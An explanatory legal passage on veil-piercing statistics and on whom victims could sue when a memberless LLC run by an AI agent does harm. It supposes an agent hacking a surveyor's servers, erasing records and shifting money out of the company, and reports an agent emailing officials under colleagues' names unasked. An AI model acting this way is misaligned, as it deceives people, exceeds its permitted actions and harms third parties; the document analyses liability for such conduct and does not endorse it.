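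In 2026, eight people pleaded guilty in an $11 million scheme whose participants altered or invented records in business registries. They used these records to open accounts at about 30 financial institutions, which relied on the false entries (Pape, 2026, *How a fraud ring weaponized New Jersey business filings*). Ohio, where ClawBank says Manfred's company is registered, has an agreement with the US Justice Department's fraud division that lists identity theft and business impersonation among its concerns (Ohio Secretary of State and U.S. Department of Justice, *Memorandum of Understanding*).

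The New Jersey scheme got past many checks, but prosecutors still had eight people to charge. If an agent had filled in the forms, they might have had no one to charge. Perjury and fraud depend on what a person knew. An employee whose name an agent used, as Mona used its colleagues' names, has not knowingly lied. Knobel adds that the threat of prison cannot deter an agent. He wants every company to have at least one human who accepts liability, with an identity check when the company forms and whenever its ownership changes.

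## How often courts hold owners liable for a company's debts

Knobel wants a human to accept liability before a company starts trading. Owners in the United States normally accept none, so anyone the company fails to pay must persuade a judge to pierce the veil and hold the owners liable. Thompson (1991), in *Piercing the Corporate Veil*, found that courts did so in about 40 percent of the cases they decided, and the figure was about a third in later samples. These percentages leave out most disputes, which end before a judge decides them, so they do not necessarily contradict Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel's 1985 complaint that piercing, like lightning, is "rare, severe, and unprincipled".

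### What a plaintiff has to show

*Corporate Justice* (McPherson and Raja, 2010) explains that a plaintiff generally has to win against the company and fail to collect before a court will consider the owner. Suppose the cyclist has won, but Ruth's Maps LLC still owes most of the $300,000 award. To reach Ruth's savings, the cyclist must usually prove that she and the company had no real separate existence, which courts call unity of interest and ownership. The cyclist must also prove that letting her keep her own assets out of reach would be a fraud or an injustice. The unpaid award does not normally count as the injustice, because everyone who asks a court to hold an owner liable for a company's debt has an unpaid debt.

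Phillip Blumberg, a scholar of corporate groups, listed a further element, that the owner's misuse of the company caused the plaintiff's loss. Judges apply these elements loosely. McPherson and Raja note that a court may pierce the corporate veil when one element is very strong and the others are missing.

Legislatures have mostly let judges decide when owners are liable for a company's debts, but Texas is an exception. Under a 1989 statute that Thompson describes, a creditor suing over a contract must show that the owner used the company to commit actual fraud, primarily for the owner's direct personal benefit. The statute also tries to stop such creditors from relying on a company's neglect of formalities. It did not address accidents, so it would not have affected the cyclist.

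Elsewhere, judges consider a long list of facts. Thompson's team recorded 85 different reasons courts gave, and later researchers grouped them into about a dozen factors. *If the Veil Doesn't Fit* (Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen, 2015) compared how often courts held owners liable when they found each factor, using Thompson's cases and a pool of later ones.

| What the court found | What it might look like in Ruth's company | Pierced, up to 1985 | Pierced, 1986–2014 |
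|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | Ruth tells a supplier that she will pay if the company can't | 94% | 90% |
| Mixed funds or property | She pays her rent from the company's account | 85% | 90% |
| Too little capital | The delivery business starts with $500 | 73% | 88% |
| Ignored formalities | The company keeps no records of its decisions | 67% | 78% |
| Domination by the owner | The company never acts except on her orders | 57% | 73% |
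| Overlap | It shares an office and staff with her other business | 57% | 55% |

The table does not show a plaintiff's odds of winning, because researchers recorded a factor when a judge mentioned finding it, and judges have more reason to mention thin capital when they are about to pierce. A judge who rules for the owner may never say whether the company had enough money. The problem is worst with labels such as "alter ego", meaning that the company was just the owner under another name. Courts pierced in 112 of the 114 later cases in which they used that label, because it is little more than a name for the decision to pierce. Benjamin Cardozo, then a New York judge, complained in 1926 that metaphors obscured the subject.

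Some factors can count against an owner whether they are present or absent. In *Finding Order in the Morass*, Macey and Mitts cite some courts that faulted an owner because the company paid dividends, and others that faulted an owner because the company paid none.

Courts developed these factors for corporations and then applied them to LLCs with few changes. A federal bankruptcy court in New York did put somewhat less emphasis on formalities, since the law requires fewer of them from an LLC, and a New Jersey court did the same and also gave less weight to the owner's control. Both adjustments make sense for a company like Ruth's. A sole owner who runs the business inevitably dominates it, and the two probably share an office. Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen worry that courts may be treating the ordinary features of a small company as signs of abuse.

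### Counting the decisions

Thompson searched the legal database Westlaw for piercing cases up to 1985, found about 2,000, and kept 1,583 after discarding those that did not concern company law. Three later studies in the *Wake Forest Law Review* applied his method to random samples of cases from the following decades. *Piercing the Mist* (Hodge and Sachs, 2008) covered the first period, McPherson and Raja covered the second, and Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen covered the third.

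| Study | Years of decisions | Decisions | Pierced overall | Contract claims | Tort claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson | Up to 1985 | 1,583 | 40.2% | 42.0% | 31.0% |
| Hodge and Sachs | 1986–1995 | 228 | 35.5% | 31.1% | 35.7% |
| McPherson and Raja | 1996–2005 | 236 | 27.1% | 30.7% | 15.0% |
| Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen | 2006–2014 | 198 | 35.4% | 31.7% | 15.6% |
| Last three combined | 1986–2014 | 662 | 32.5% | 31.2% | 21.0% |

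A tort is a wrong such as careless driving, so the last column applies to the cyclist. The overall column also includes claims under statutes and a few criminal cases.

McPherson and Raja thought that piercing was in steady decline. The rate in the next sample rose back to 35 percent, and Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen concluded that the piercing rate had settled in the low thirties during the 1990s. Rates for single years are unreliable because they are based on so few cases. In Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen's sample, the rate was 50 percent in 2006 and 18 percent in 2007, with only about twenty cases from each year.

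The drop since Thompson's time looks real, and may be larger than his figure suggests. He included 164 cases in which a company asked the court to pierce its own veil, usually to claim a benefit available only if the law treated the company and its owner as one. Courts agreed in 13 percent of these cases. Without them, Thompson's overall rate would have been 43 percent. The later samples contain only 11 such cases, too few to affect the result.

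The rate also depends on which rulings researchers count as decisions. Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen counted a case as a loss for the plaintiff if the judge dismissed the piercing claim early, but left the case out if the judge let the claim go forward, because nobody had yet decided whether to pierce. McPherson and Raja also left out cases in which the claim survived an early challenge. This is a sensible way to count final decisions, but it means the figures include early wins for owners but not for plaintiffs.

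Oh (2010), in *Veil-Piercing*, used a different method on a larger set of 2,908 cases decided between 1658 and 2006. Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen report that he left out LLCs and other unincorporated businesses, and that his results differed from the earlier ones even for the same years. He found that courts pierced the veil in 46 percent of contract cases and 53 percent of tort cases, both well above the rates in the table. The results depend so much on how researchers sort the cases that "about a third" is a rough figure.

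The figure also combines corporations and LLCs. Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen did not calculate a separate rate for LLCs, and they called for someone to do so. They cite a Colorado appeals court that pierced the veil of a single-member LLC, so Ruth could not assume that choosing an LLC would protect her.

### Do accident victims do better than creditors?

Thompson found that courts pierced the corporate veil in 42 percent of contract cases and 31 percent of tort cases. Most earlier commentators had expected the opposite, because tort victims, unlike lenders, cannot negotiate terms in advance.

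Hodge and Sachs found a small advantage for tort claims in the following decade, but it rested on 28 tort cases and disappeared in the next two samples. Across all three samples, plaintiffs won 21 of 100 tort cases and 96 of 308 contract cases (31%). If courts treated the two alike, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in twenty.

Oh thinks that fraud explains much of Thompson's result. A supplier who extends credit to a company because its owner lied about its assets can describe the dispute as a broken contract or as a tort. Thompson had no separate category for fraud, so these cases fell into other categories. Courts nearly always pierce when they find misrepresentation. If most of the fraud cases were counted as contract cases, they would raise the piercing rate for contract claims without showing that courts prefer ordinary creditors. When Oh put fraud in its own category,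 fraud claims succeeded most often, and tort claims succeeded more often than contract claims.

Thompson's numbers give this explanation some support. Hodge and Sachs report that misrepresentation appeared in about 30 percent of the contract cases in his study where courts pierced the veil, or roughly 98 of 327. Removing those cases lowers the contract rate from 42 to about 34 percent, which closes most of the gap with tort. But Thompson says that courts still pierced more often in contract cases than in tort cases after he removed misrepresentation cases from both groups.

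His tort cases also included an unusually high share, about two-thirds, in which the plaintiff tried to hold a corporate shareholder liable. Courts pierced the veil less often against such owners than against individuals. Their apparent reluctance to help accident victims may therefore partly reflect a reluctance to hold parent companies liable.

Many lawsuits do not fit neatly into either category. Boyd and Hoffman (2010), in *Disputing Limited Liability*, read the complaints in 690 federal suits and found that nearly 19 percent made both contract and tort claims. The parties may drop most of these claims before a judge writes an opinion, so a researcher who reads only the opinion will classify the suit by whatever claims are left. Boyd and Hoffman still found that plaintiffs who had dealt with the company by choice were about 17 percentage points more likely to win their piercing motions.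 Their best guess is that such plaintiffs have stronger cases, with losses that are larger and easier to prove.

The studies disagree too much to show whether the cyclist would do better than an unpaid supplier. A supplier Ruth had lied to would have an advantage, because courts usually hold owners liable when they find misrepresentation, and the cyclist cannot accuse Ruth of misrepresentation.

### Which owners lose

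None of the four studies in the table found a case in which a court made the shareholders of a publicly traded company pay. Thompson's sample had nine cases involving publicly traded companies, and the later samples had thirteen. Thompson suggests that courts protect these shareholders because stock markets depend on it, since nobody would buy a few shares in a large company if doing so put their house at risk.

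Piercing is a danger for owners of small companies. Thompson found that courts pierced in about half the cases against companies with one owner, 46 percent of cases against those with two or three, and 35 percent against those with more than three. In the later samples, the rate was 39 percent for companies with one owner and highest, at 49 percent, for those with two or three.

The owner's role in the business also matters. Courts pierced somewhat more often against shareholders who were also officers or directors than against those who were only shareholders. Thompson found six cases against owners whom the court described as passive, and the owner won five of them. These cases are the closest on record to that of an owner who passes a bank's identity check and then leaves everything to an AI agent. Six cases are too few to prove much, but the result makes sense because domination is one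 of the standard grounds for piercing, and an owner who never gives orders is hard to accuse of it. Letting an agent run the company could therefore make its owner harder to hold liable, at least if she put in enough money and didn't take it out again.

Courts pierce less often against parent companies than against individual owners. They pierced against a parent in 37 percent of cases in Thompson's sample, and in only 20 percent in the later samples. Blumberg thought the law should do the opposite. He argued that limited liability exists to attract investors, and that it serves no such purpose when a parent supplies all of its subsidiary's capital. John Matheson studied parent companies separately in 2009, using decisions from 1990 to 2008. According to McPherson and Raja, he found that courts were three times as likely to pierce in contract cases as in tort cases, and that companies and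 other entities succeeded as plaintiffs more than twice as often as individuals.

Matheson's findings matter for any AI-run company owned by another company, as every participant in Delaware's proposed trial would be. Even if the cyclist pierced the veil of Atlas AIC, the award would reach only the assets of Ruth's Maps LLC. The cyclist would have to pierce a second veil to reach Ruth's own assets.

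Whether the plaintiff was an individual or a company made little difference in Thompson's cases, but it has since become important. From 1986 to 2014, individuals won 22 percent of their cases and companies 40 percent. Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen doubted that company lawyers were just choosing stronger cases, because companies' share of the cases had barely changed. Governments have generally done best, winning 58 percent of their cases in Thompson's data and 53 percent in the later samples, often because a statute gave the court a reason to look past the company. Results varied widely by statute, though. In the later samples, courts pierced the veil in 8 of 15 environmental cases and none of 18 discrimination cases, so the owner of a company whose agent screens job applicants might be less likely to be held liable for its discrimination.

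Differences between states also matter to founders who can choose where to form a company. In the studies that recorded which state's law applied, courts applying Ohio law pierced the veil in 17 of 30 cases, while those applying Delaware law did so in 3 of 20, all of them after 2005. These are few cases, and Thompson warned that the differences among states in his data could be due to chance.

Forming a company in Delaware may not guarantee that courts will apply Delaware's rules on piercing. Thompson doubted that the internal affairs doctrine always covers piercing, because piercing concerns a company's relations with outsiders. An influential restatement of American law favors the rules of the state where a company was formed, and Texas adopted that approach by statute. But states have sometimes insisted on their own law to protect residents. Wisconsin, for example, made shareholders of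 out-of-state companies liable for the unpaid wages of people who worked in Wisconsin.

### What happens to the other lawsuits

All these percentages are based on judges' decisions, and few disputes reach one. Thompson cautioned that his cases might not represent all piercing suits, let alone all the times someone could have sued. An owner with an obviously underfunded company, for instance, has good reason to settle before trial. Thompson quotes Richard Posner's remark that a person who read only piercing cases would think companies set up affiliates to mislead creditors.

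Boyd and Hoffman tried to get around this problem by searching for complaints that mentioned piercing, as most courts require when plaintiffs seek it. They searched complaints filed in federal courts from 2000 to 2005 and followed each case to its end. In the 690 suits, plaintiffs asked courts to pierce the veils of 870 entities. About two-thirds of the suits settled.

The researchers also recorded the outcome of more than 550 motions about piercing. About half gave the plaintiff an intermediate success, such as defeating a request to dismiss the claim. The plaintiff lost 15 percent. Courts pierced on the merits in 10 percent, and in another 10 percent the plaintiff won by default, usually because the defendant never turned up. The remaining motions were still undecided when the parties settled.

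These results can support almost any view of how strong limited liability is. Plaintiffs won about 85 percent of the motions that a judge decided, excluding defaults. Boyd and Hoffman also calculate that plaintiffs got some value from the piercing claim in nearly 78 percent of suits. But only one motion in ten led a court to pierce after considering the merits.

The success rate among decided cases can differ greatly from a claimant's chances at filing. Suppose 100 people sue and 67 of them settle. If the other 33 cases all reach a decision and courts hold the owner liable in a third of them, 11 of the original 100 plaintiffs get an order against the owner. The success rate would be 33 percent among decisions and 11 percent among complaints. Neither rate would count as successes the plaintiffs who settled for a good sum because the owner was afraid of losing.

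Boyd and Hoffman's 78 percent counts settlements too generously, because it treats every settlement as a success if the piercing claim was still pending, even if the owner paid nothing. Settlement terms are rarely public, so there is usually no way to check whether the owner paid. Under a stricter definition, a suit succeeds only if a court pierces, or if the parties settle after arguing about piercing in court and the judge has not rejected the claim. Boyd and Hoffman's statistical model then gives a plaintiff suing a very small company about a 20 percent chance of success. That is probably the most useful figure for someone in the cyclist's position, although the study covered only federal courts and the cyclist might well sue in a state court.

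A company's size mattered more than its legal form. Plaintiffs had roughly an 80 percent chance of winning a piercing motion against a company with fewer than 300 employees, but less than 20 percent against one with more than 2,100. The estimate for large companies is very uncertain because the sample contained few of them. Boyd and Hoffman suspect that judges are applying a rough sense of fairness and don't think a tiny business deserves the same protection. They found little difference between LLCs, which made up about 13 percent of the entities, and corporations. Plaintiffs did somewhat worse, though, against LLCs owned by other companies than against corporations with the same kind of owner.

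Companies formed in one state and based in another were also about 10 percentage points less likely to lose the case. Boyd and Hoffman treat forming a company out of state as a rough sign that it had good lawyers. The protection may come from the careful records those lawyers keep. If so, a founder would gain little from only forming the company in Wyoming.

Their model was poor at predicting how whole cases would end. Using everything they had recorded about a case reduced its errors by only 2 percent. Some of the remaining errors may be due to luck, and some may be due to facts that never reach a court file, such as how much money the owner has.

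### Do judges mean what they say?

Judicial opinions may be a biased sample of disputes, and they may also be a poor guide to why judges pierce the corporate veil. Macey and Mitts believe that judges usually reach sensible results but explain them badly. They think the traditional factors stand in for three real reasons: carrying out the purpose of a statute, stopping owners from obtaining credit by misrepresentation, and preventing the owners of a failing company from moving its money to themselves or to favored creditors.

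They tested this idea by using software to classify the text of 9,380 federal and state opinions. Their three reasons predicted outcomes better than the factors judges recite. Too little capital was an especially poor predictor, and they found no case in which a court had pierced the corporate veil for that reason alone. They point out that legislatures generally allow people to start companies with very little money, so it would be odd for judges to punish owners just for doing so.

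This seems to conflict with the 88 percent piercing rate in cases where courts found too little capital. It also seems to conflict with Boyd and Hoffman's finding that plaintiffs who alleged too little capital were 14 percentage points more likely to win a piercing motion. But thin capital often accompanies worse conduct by the owner. An owner who drains the company's account leaves it short of capital, and a judge may mention the shortage while objecting to the draining. Boyd and Hoffman say that the allegation probably reflects stronger facts rather than causing the win.

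Macey and Mitts use broad categories, which fit the cases more easily, and they rely on written opinions that Boyd and Hoffman distrust. If Macey and Mitts are right, though, the cyclist probably can't collect from Ruth. Ruth broke no special statute, misled nobody and took nothing out of the company. She only put in too little money to pay for a serious accident. The cyclist would have a stronger case if Ruth had emptied the company's account after the crash, because Macey and Mitts expect courts to undo that kind of transfer.

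### Applying the record to companies run by AI

These studies cover decisions only up to 2014, long before an agent like Luna could run a shop. They are still relevant to companies that have a known owner and an AI manager. Such a company would probably be small, with one owner and few employees, and courts have most readily held owners liable for the debts of companies like that.

An AI agent running a company could record every decision, keep the paperwork in order, and avoid mixing the company's money with its owner's by mistake, all at almost no cost. This would remove two of the plaintiff's usual arguments, that the owner and company shared money and that the company neglected its paperwork. If the agent kept the records honestly, they would also show exactly when the owner took money out.

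How courts would treat misrepresentation by an agent is harder to predict. Mona emailed Swedish officials under the names of Andon Labs employees, though the company running the café had not asked it to. If an agent told a similar lie to obtain credit, the supplier could sue the company for fraud. To hold the owner liable too, the supplier would probably have to show that the owner knew about the lie or benefited from it. The studies don't show how courts would treat an owner who had simply let the software negotiate, because humans made the false statements in the cases they covered.

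Neither the one-in-three rate nor the 20 percent that Boyd and Hoffman's model suggests for the smallest firms applies to victims of a memberless company. Every case in these studies had an identifiable owner, whether a person or another company, for the plaintiff to pursue. Plaintiffs who could not find an owner with money had little reason to ask for piercing, so such disputes would rarely appear in the data even if they were common.

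One group of Boyd and Hoffman's cases shows why it matters to plaintiffs whether a company has an owner. A lawyer at a Chicago firm that represents unions told them that the firm files dozens of suits a month over employee benefits, mostly against very small businesses that it does not expect to appear in court. The firm wins by default and can then go after the owners' wages, which the lawyer believed makes the owners more willing to settle. A memberless company that ignored a lawsuit would also lose by default, but the plaintiff could collect only what the company still had.

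## Whom a court could reach when a company has no members

A company with no members has no owner whom a court could hold liable by piercing the corporate veil. Anyone the company harms must find someone else who is legally liable and able to pay, or accept whatever assets the company has left.

Suppose Ruth forms Contour LLC in Wyoming to sell elevation maps. She puts in $50,000, adopts an operating agreement that leaves every decision to an AI agent, and withdraws. Assume Bayern is right and the company lawfully continues without her. A year later, while looking for better data, the agent breaks into the servers of a surveying business in California and erases the business's records. Omar, who owns the business and had never heard of Contour, loses $2 million.

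### The company's own money

Contour is the easiest defendant, because the agent is its instrument and the break-in is therefore its act.

Some claims also require proof of intent. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which lets hacking victims sue, applies to intentional access. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, warns that an AI system may cause harm without any human or company having the state of mind that a law requires. American courts have sometimes combined what several employees of a large company knew to deal with a similar problem, but Contour has no employees. Omar could also sue for negligence, which depends on how a reasonable business would have behaved, not on intent.

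Omar will find it harder to collect a judgment than to win one. If Contour still has its $50,000, he recovers 2.5 percent of his loss, before legal fees. Petrin thinks courts can already reach assets under an AI's control through ordinary orders and enforcement. He is right about money in a bank, because the bank will obey the order. A court is less certain to reach cryptocurrency if only the agent has the key, although the issuers of the main dollar-linked tokens can freeze them. If an exchange holds the cryptocurrency, it can hand over the customer's balance.

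### People who control a company without owning it

Courts have occasionally pierced the veil against someone who owned nothing on paper. In *Freeman v. Complex Computing* (1997), a leading case, a federal appeals court applied New York law. Jason Glazier held no shares and no office in the company, but he ran it, controlled its bank account and received most of its revenue. The court agreed that he was its "equitable owner", someone with an owner's control and benefits but no title. But it sent the case back because the trial judge had not found that Glazier used his control to commit a fraud or other wrong against the plaintiff.

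Omar could use this reasoning if a human had kept some control over the business. A friend of Ruth's who could rewrite the agent's instructions, and who collected a "consulting fee" equal to Contour's profits, would closely resemble Glazier. But if the agent makes every decision, the only controller is a program, which Omar can't sue, so this doctrine helps him less the more closely a founder follows Bayern's steps.

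Omar might instead argue that Ruth never really left. A password that let her replace the agent, personal spending from Contour's account, or a right to its payouts that she had never given away would support this. If she kept nothing, the argument is weak. Even if it succeeds, he must still ask a court to pierce the veil, as the cyclist did. Courts do that in roughly a third of the veil-piercing cases they decide, and $50,000 may have been reasonable capital for selling maps.

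Omar would also gain little by proving that Contour should have dissolved 90 days after Ruth left, because the 2013 revision of the uniform act keeps limited liability in place after dissolution.

The state in which he sues could affect his chances. Halabi (2015), in *Veil-Piercing's Procedure*, writes that Maryland requires clear and convincing evidence and generally doesn't let juries decide whether to pierce the veil. North Dakota requires only that the plaintiff's case be more likely than not, and its courts pierce the veil unusually often. At least ten states and the District of Columbia give plaintiffs a fairly clear right to a jury. Jurors might be reluctant to accept that nobody is responsible for a $2 million loss, but he would still need someone behind the company to sue.

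### Ruth's own carelessness

Omar has a better claim against Ruth for what she did herself. Limited liability does not protect people from liability for their own wrongs, and California law makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Omar would have to prove that Ruth owed him a duty of care, that she breached it, and that the breach caused a loss the law compensates. *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), California's leading case on duty, treats foreseeability of harm as a major consideration.

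In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand held that leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a monthly review by a human with power to stop the agent would have cost $6,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a $2 million loss from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The review would have saved an expected $10,000 a year (0.005 × $2,000,000), so Ruth was careless to do without it. If it had cut the risk by only 0.2 percentage points, the expected saving would have been $4,000 a year, and she would not have been careless.

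Nobody has reliable figures of this kind for a particular agent, and juries seldom do the calculation. But the formula shows why Bayern's design could count against Ruth. Most people who use software can easily correct it when it goes wrong, and she deliberately gave up that ability.

Ruth would answer that nobody expects a map seller's software to commit burglary. She could also cite the rule that negligence law usually does not compensate purely financial losses. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that businesses near a huge gas leak could not recover lost income when they had suffered no injury or property damage. Omar would therefore have to persuade a judge that his erased records count as damaged property, and courts have disagreed on this. The cyclist would not face this problem because the cyclist's injuries are physical.

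Some scholars want strict liability for AI, which would make Ruth pay even if she had been careful. Petrin opposes a general rule of strict liability because the risks of AI vary so much with its use. He also expects few cases in which everyone took reasonable care and a victim goes uncompensated, since harm usually traces back to a failure in design, testing, deployment or supervision. That is reassuring about ordinary companies, but Contour has nobody to do the supervising, so Omar's case would depend on what Ruth did before she left. The decisions Petrin surveys mostly concern businesses that were still selling or running the software, so they give limited guidance about a founder who had left.

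### What AB 316 changes

Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, enacted as AB 316 and in force since January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from blaming harm on the AI's autonomy. The law firm Baker Botts describes the law as narrow but targeted.

Omar, like any plaintiff, must still prove every element of his claims, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). CITED, a technology policy group that supported the bill, agreed that it would not make cases easier to prove. Business groups worried that courts would read it to exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. Senators amended the bill that September to clarify its effect on defenses and evidence, according to a later analysis, the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025). The final text lets defendants present evidence about causation,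 foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

The committee knew of no defendant who had won by blaming an autonomous AI. It cited a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about a bereavement fare. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

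Contour plainly "used" the agent, so it could not raise the defense. Ruth probably couldn't either, since she chose the agent and put it to work. She could still argue that no reasonable person would have foreseen the break-in. The statute allows that argument, even though it is very similar to the barred defense.

AB 316 also does not change limited liability. Unlike Air Canada's chatbot, Contour is a separate legal entity, so Ruth could blame the company rather than the software it used. The statute still expressly allows evidence of another entity's fault.

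How much this helps Ruth depends on which state's law divides the damages. Suppose a jury assigns 70 percent of the fault to Contour and 30 percent to Ruth. In California, each defendant at fault is generally responsible for all of the plaintiff's economic loss, so Ruth would owe whatever part of the $2 million Contour did not pay. In Wyoming, each defendant owes only its own share, so Ruth would owe $600,000 and Omar would bear most of the other $1.4 million. California law would probably apply, because the damage happened there and the internal affairs doctrine does not cover what a company does to outsiders.

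### The agent's developer

The developer may be the only potential defendant with $2 million. Since *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), California has held manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products without proof of carelessness. Under an influential restatement of American law, a product can be defective in its manufacture, design or warnings, and a person claiming a design defect must normally show that a reasonable alternative design existed. Omar would have to show that the agent was defective when it left the developer and that the defect led to the break-in.

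Petrin finds courts fairly open to claims against developers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida held that the companies behind a chatbot owed a duty of care because releasing it created a foreseeable risk. The plaintiffs alleged that the chatbot had led their child to suicide, and the case later settled. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a California court indicated that a software vendor could be liable for discrimination where employers had delegated hiring decisions to its tool. But in 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit over ChatGPT's output. Petrin reports that in cases about false output, courts have given weight to warnings and to the care a developer took, and have not held developers liable just for releasing a system they knew could make mistakes.

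Those defendants supplied a product that people were using more or less as intended. Contour's agent might combine one firm's language model, another firm's agent software and Ruth's own instructions. Each supplier would blame the other, and both would blame Ruth if she had removed a safeguard. Baker McKenzie expects the existing rules on component parts and failures to warn to play a significant role in California cases about agents. But applying those rules requires evidence of why the agent acted as it did, which Omar would have trouble getting from an abandoned company.

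Product liability, like negligence, is hard to use for financial losses because it generally covers only injuries to people and damage to property. A cyclist hit by a delivery robot would have a much more conventional claim.

### Money that has left the company

Suppose that after the break-in the agent sends $25,000 to a second company it has set up and prepays $20,000 for a year of computing. Contour then has $5,000 left.

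Most states have adopted the Uniform Voidable Transactions Act or its predecessor, which let creditors undo certain transfers. Omar could attack any payment that Contour made with intent to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors. The act's other main test would be easier for him to use against a payment made by a program, because it does not depend on intent. It lets him undo a transfer if Contour did not receive reasonably equivalent value and the transfer left it insolvent or with unreasonably small assets for its business. The $25,000 was a gift, so he should be able to recover it if the second company still has it. The computing payment would probably stand, because Contour received something worth about the same. Omar could then collect $30,000, or 1.5 percent of his loss.

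The act does not help Omar against Ruth, because it reverses payments made by a debtor, and she paid her $50,000 into the company. If she took money out when she left, he could try to recover it.

A claim against the second company for its own assets is more ambitious. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York pedestrian was hit by a taxi whose owner had divided a fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court distinguished between holding the owner liable and holding the companies liable together on the ground that they really ran a single business. Halabi lists the second theory, called enterprise liability, among the claims plaintiffs turn to when piercing is difficult. One program running several companies from a common pool of money would be good evidence of a single business. But states differ, and the Texas Supreme Court rejected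 a version of the theory in 2008.

Reverse piercing makes a company pay its owner's debt. Delaware's Court of Chancery accepted a limited form of it in *Manichaean Capital v. Exela Technologies* (2021). Omar doesn't need it against Contour, which already owes him the money. It could help if he won his negligence case against Ruth and found that she kept her savings in another LLC. Courts seem to have used it rarely in the early years of LLCs. *More Than a Decade of LLP and LLC Case Law* (Miller, 2007) has about twenty pages on ordinary piercing and two on reverse piercing.

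In a conventional group, a creditor can sometimes pierce one company's veil to reach its owner, then reverse pierce to reach a sister company. A memberless group has no owner to connect its companies. The lack of an owner also weakens a claim that a new company is a mere continuation of the old one, because courts usually look for common owners.

### The nearest precedents

No DAO is quite like Contour, but plaintiffs have sued several DAOs that had no evident owner to name. The clearest decision is *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. bZeroX LLC ran trading software on a blockchain until August 2021, when it transferred control to the DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, alleged that the founders expected the transfer to put the software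 beyond regulators' reach.

The CFTC served its lawsuit through a help chat box on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. Nobody appeared for the DAO. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* suggests one reason was that anyone who defended it risked being identified as a member. Judge William Orrick held that the DAO was an unincorporated association and therefore a "person" under federal commodities law. He entered a default judgment for $643,542, the maximum penalty of $214,514 for each of three violations, and permanently barred further violations.

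The judge also ordered the website shut down, reasoning that this might be the only way to give the ban any effect. According to the CFTC (2023), the order extended to outside firms that provided web hosting or domain registration. These firms have offices and employees, so a court can enforce an order against them even if it can't find anyone at the DAO.

The decision provides weaker support for making a human pay. A default judgment carries limited weight as precedent, although four industry groups filed arguments against the CFTC's position. Humans were also easy to find in this case. The founders had already settled with the CFTC, whose separate order held them liable both for controlling the earlier company and as members of the DAO. Their activities in the United States, including advertising the software on Twitter, helped establish the court's jurisdiction.

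Private plaintiffs have had some success too. Before the CFTC's victory, a court accepted that token holders in bZx DAO, as Ooki was previously known, could be partners. Proskauer's *DAO Deemed General Partnership in Negligence Suit over Crypto Hack* reports that the theft victims sued the DAO and its partners for negligence, alleging that they had failed to secure deposits and supervise developers. Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* (2023) warns that the ruling could make every member liable for an entire claim.

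In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), from the same Northern District of California court, an investor who had lost money on Lido's tokens sued the DAO and four investment firms. Lido did not respond, but a company called Dolphin CL argued that Lido was autonomous software and so could not be sued. Judge Vince Chhabria answered that its alleged actions were those of "an entity run by people". Token holders voted on its decisions, it kept a treasury, and it had hired more than 70 employees.

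In California, two or more persons who carry on a business for profit as co-owners are partners, even if they never meant to form a partnership. Judge Chhabria dismissed the claims against one of the four firms but let the case proceed against the other three, which had allegedly taken or planned an active part in running Lido. Goldman, in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, doubts there is a clear way to tell which token holders are partners. He also notes that the judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so he had to assume that the complaint was true.

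Lido's argument failed because people were running Lido, but Contour could truthfully make the same argument. Contour has no voters or employees, and Ruth alone is not "two or more persons". Contour is also a registered LLC, while the partnership rule covers businesses that never chose a legal form. The DAO cases therefore support a judgment against Contour but do little to identify a human who must pay it. They would matter more if several people had set up Contour and still ran it together, and a court decided that it had never been a valid LLC.

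### Orders that work without a human

Omar could serve Contour more easily than the CFTC served Ooki, because an LLC must have a registered agent. If Contour ignored the lawsuit, he could ask for a default judgment and then have its bank account seized.

The company's money might be gone before the court reaches a judgment. In *Grupo Mexicano de Desarrollo v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999), the US Supreme Court held that federal courts generally cannot freeze a defendant's assets before judgment just to protect a claim for damages. But state attachment laws sometimes let a plaintiff secure property before judgment, and the Uniform Voidable Transactions Act allows orders against further transfers. In an emergency, a judge can act without warning the defendant, which would be important with an agent that can empty an account in seconds.

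A court could put a human in control by appointing a receiver to take charge of Contour's property. Contour's operating agreement requires the company to follow the program, but a private agreement does not bind the court. The receiver could instruct the bank, have the cloud provider suspend the agent and search the records for transfers to recover. This would work well if Contour's assets were with firms that obey American courts, but badly if the agent kept the only key to a cryptocurrency wallet on a server that nobody could find. Receivers also charge fees, which could use up much of $50,000.

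Omar might also force Contour into bankruptcy. If a company has fewer than twelve creditors, one creditor with a large enough undisputed claim can file the petition, and an unpaid judgment would normally qualify. A trustee would then take over Contour's property and could undo its transfers for the benefit of all its creditors.

Dissolving Contour would help him less. If Wyoming's secretary of state closed the company for ignoring a subpoena, that would neither produce money to pay him nor delete the agent, which could carry on from another server without a company.

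### Crimes by the people who helped

A prosecutor would need more than carelessness, and would look for a human who knew what the agent was going to do. Under *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), a person aids a federal crime if they do something to further it, intend it to happen, and know in advance what it involves. Federal law also punishes someone who willfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves. That rule would cover Ruth if she had built Contour to steal data, because she would have used the agent as a tool.

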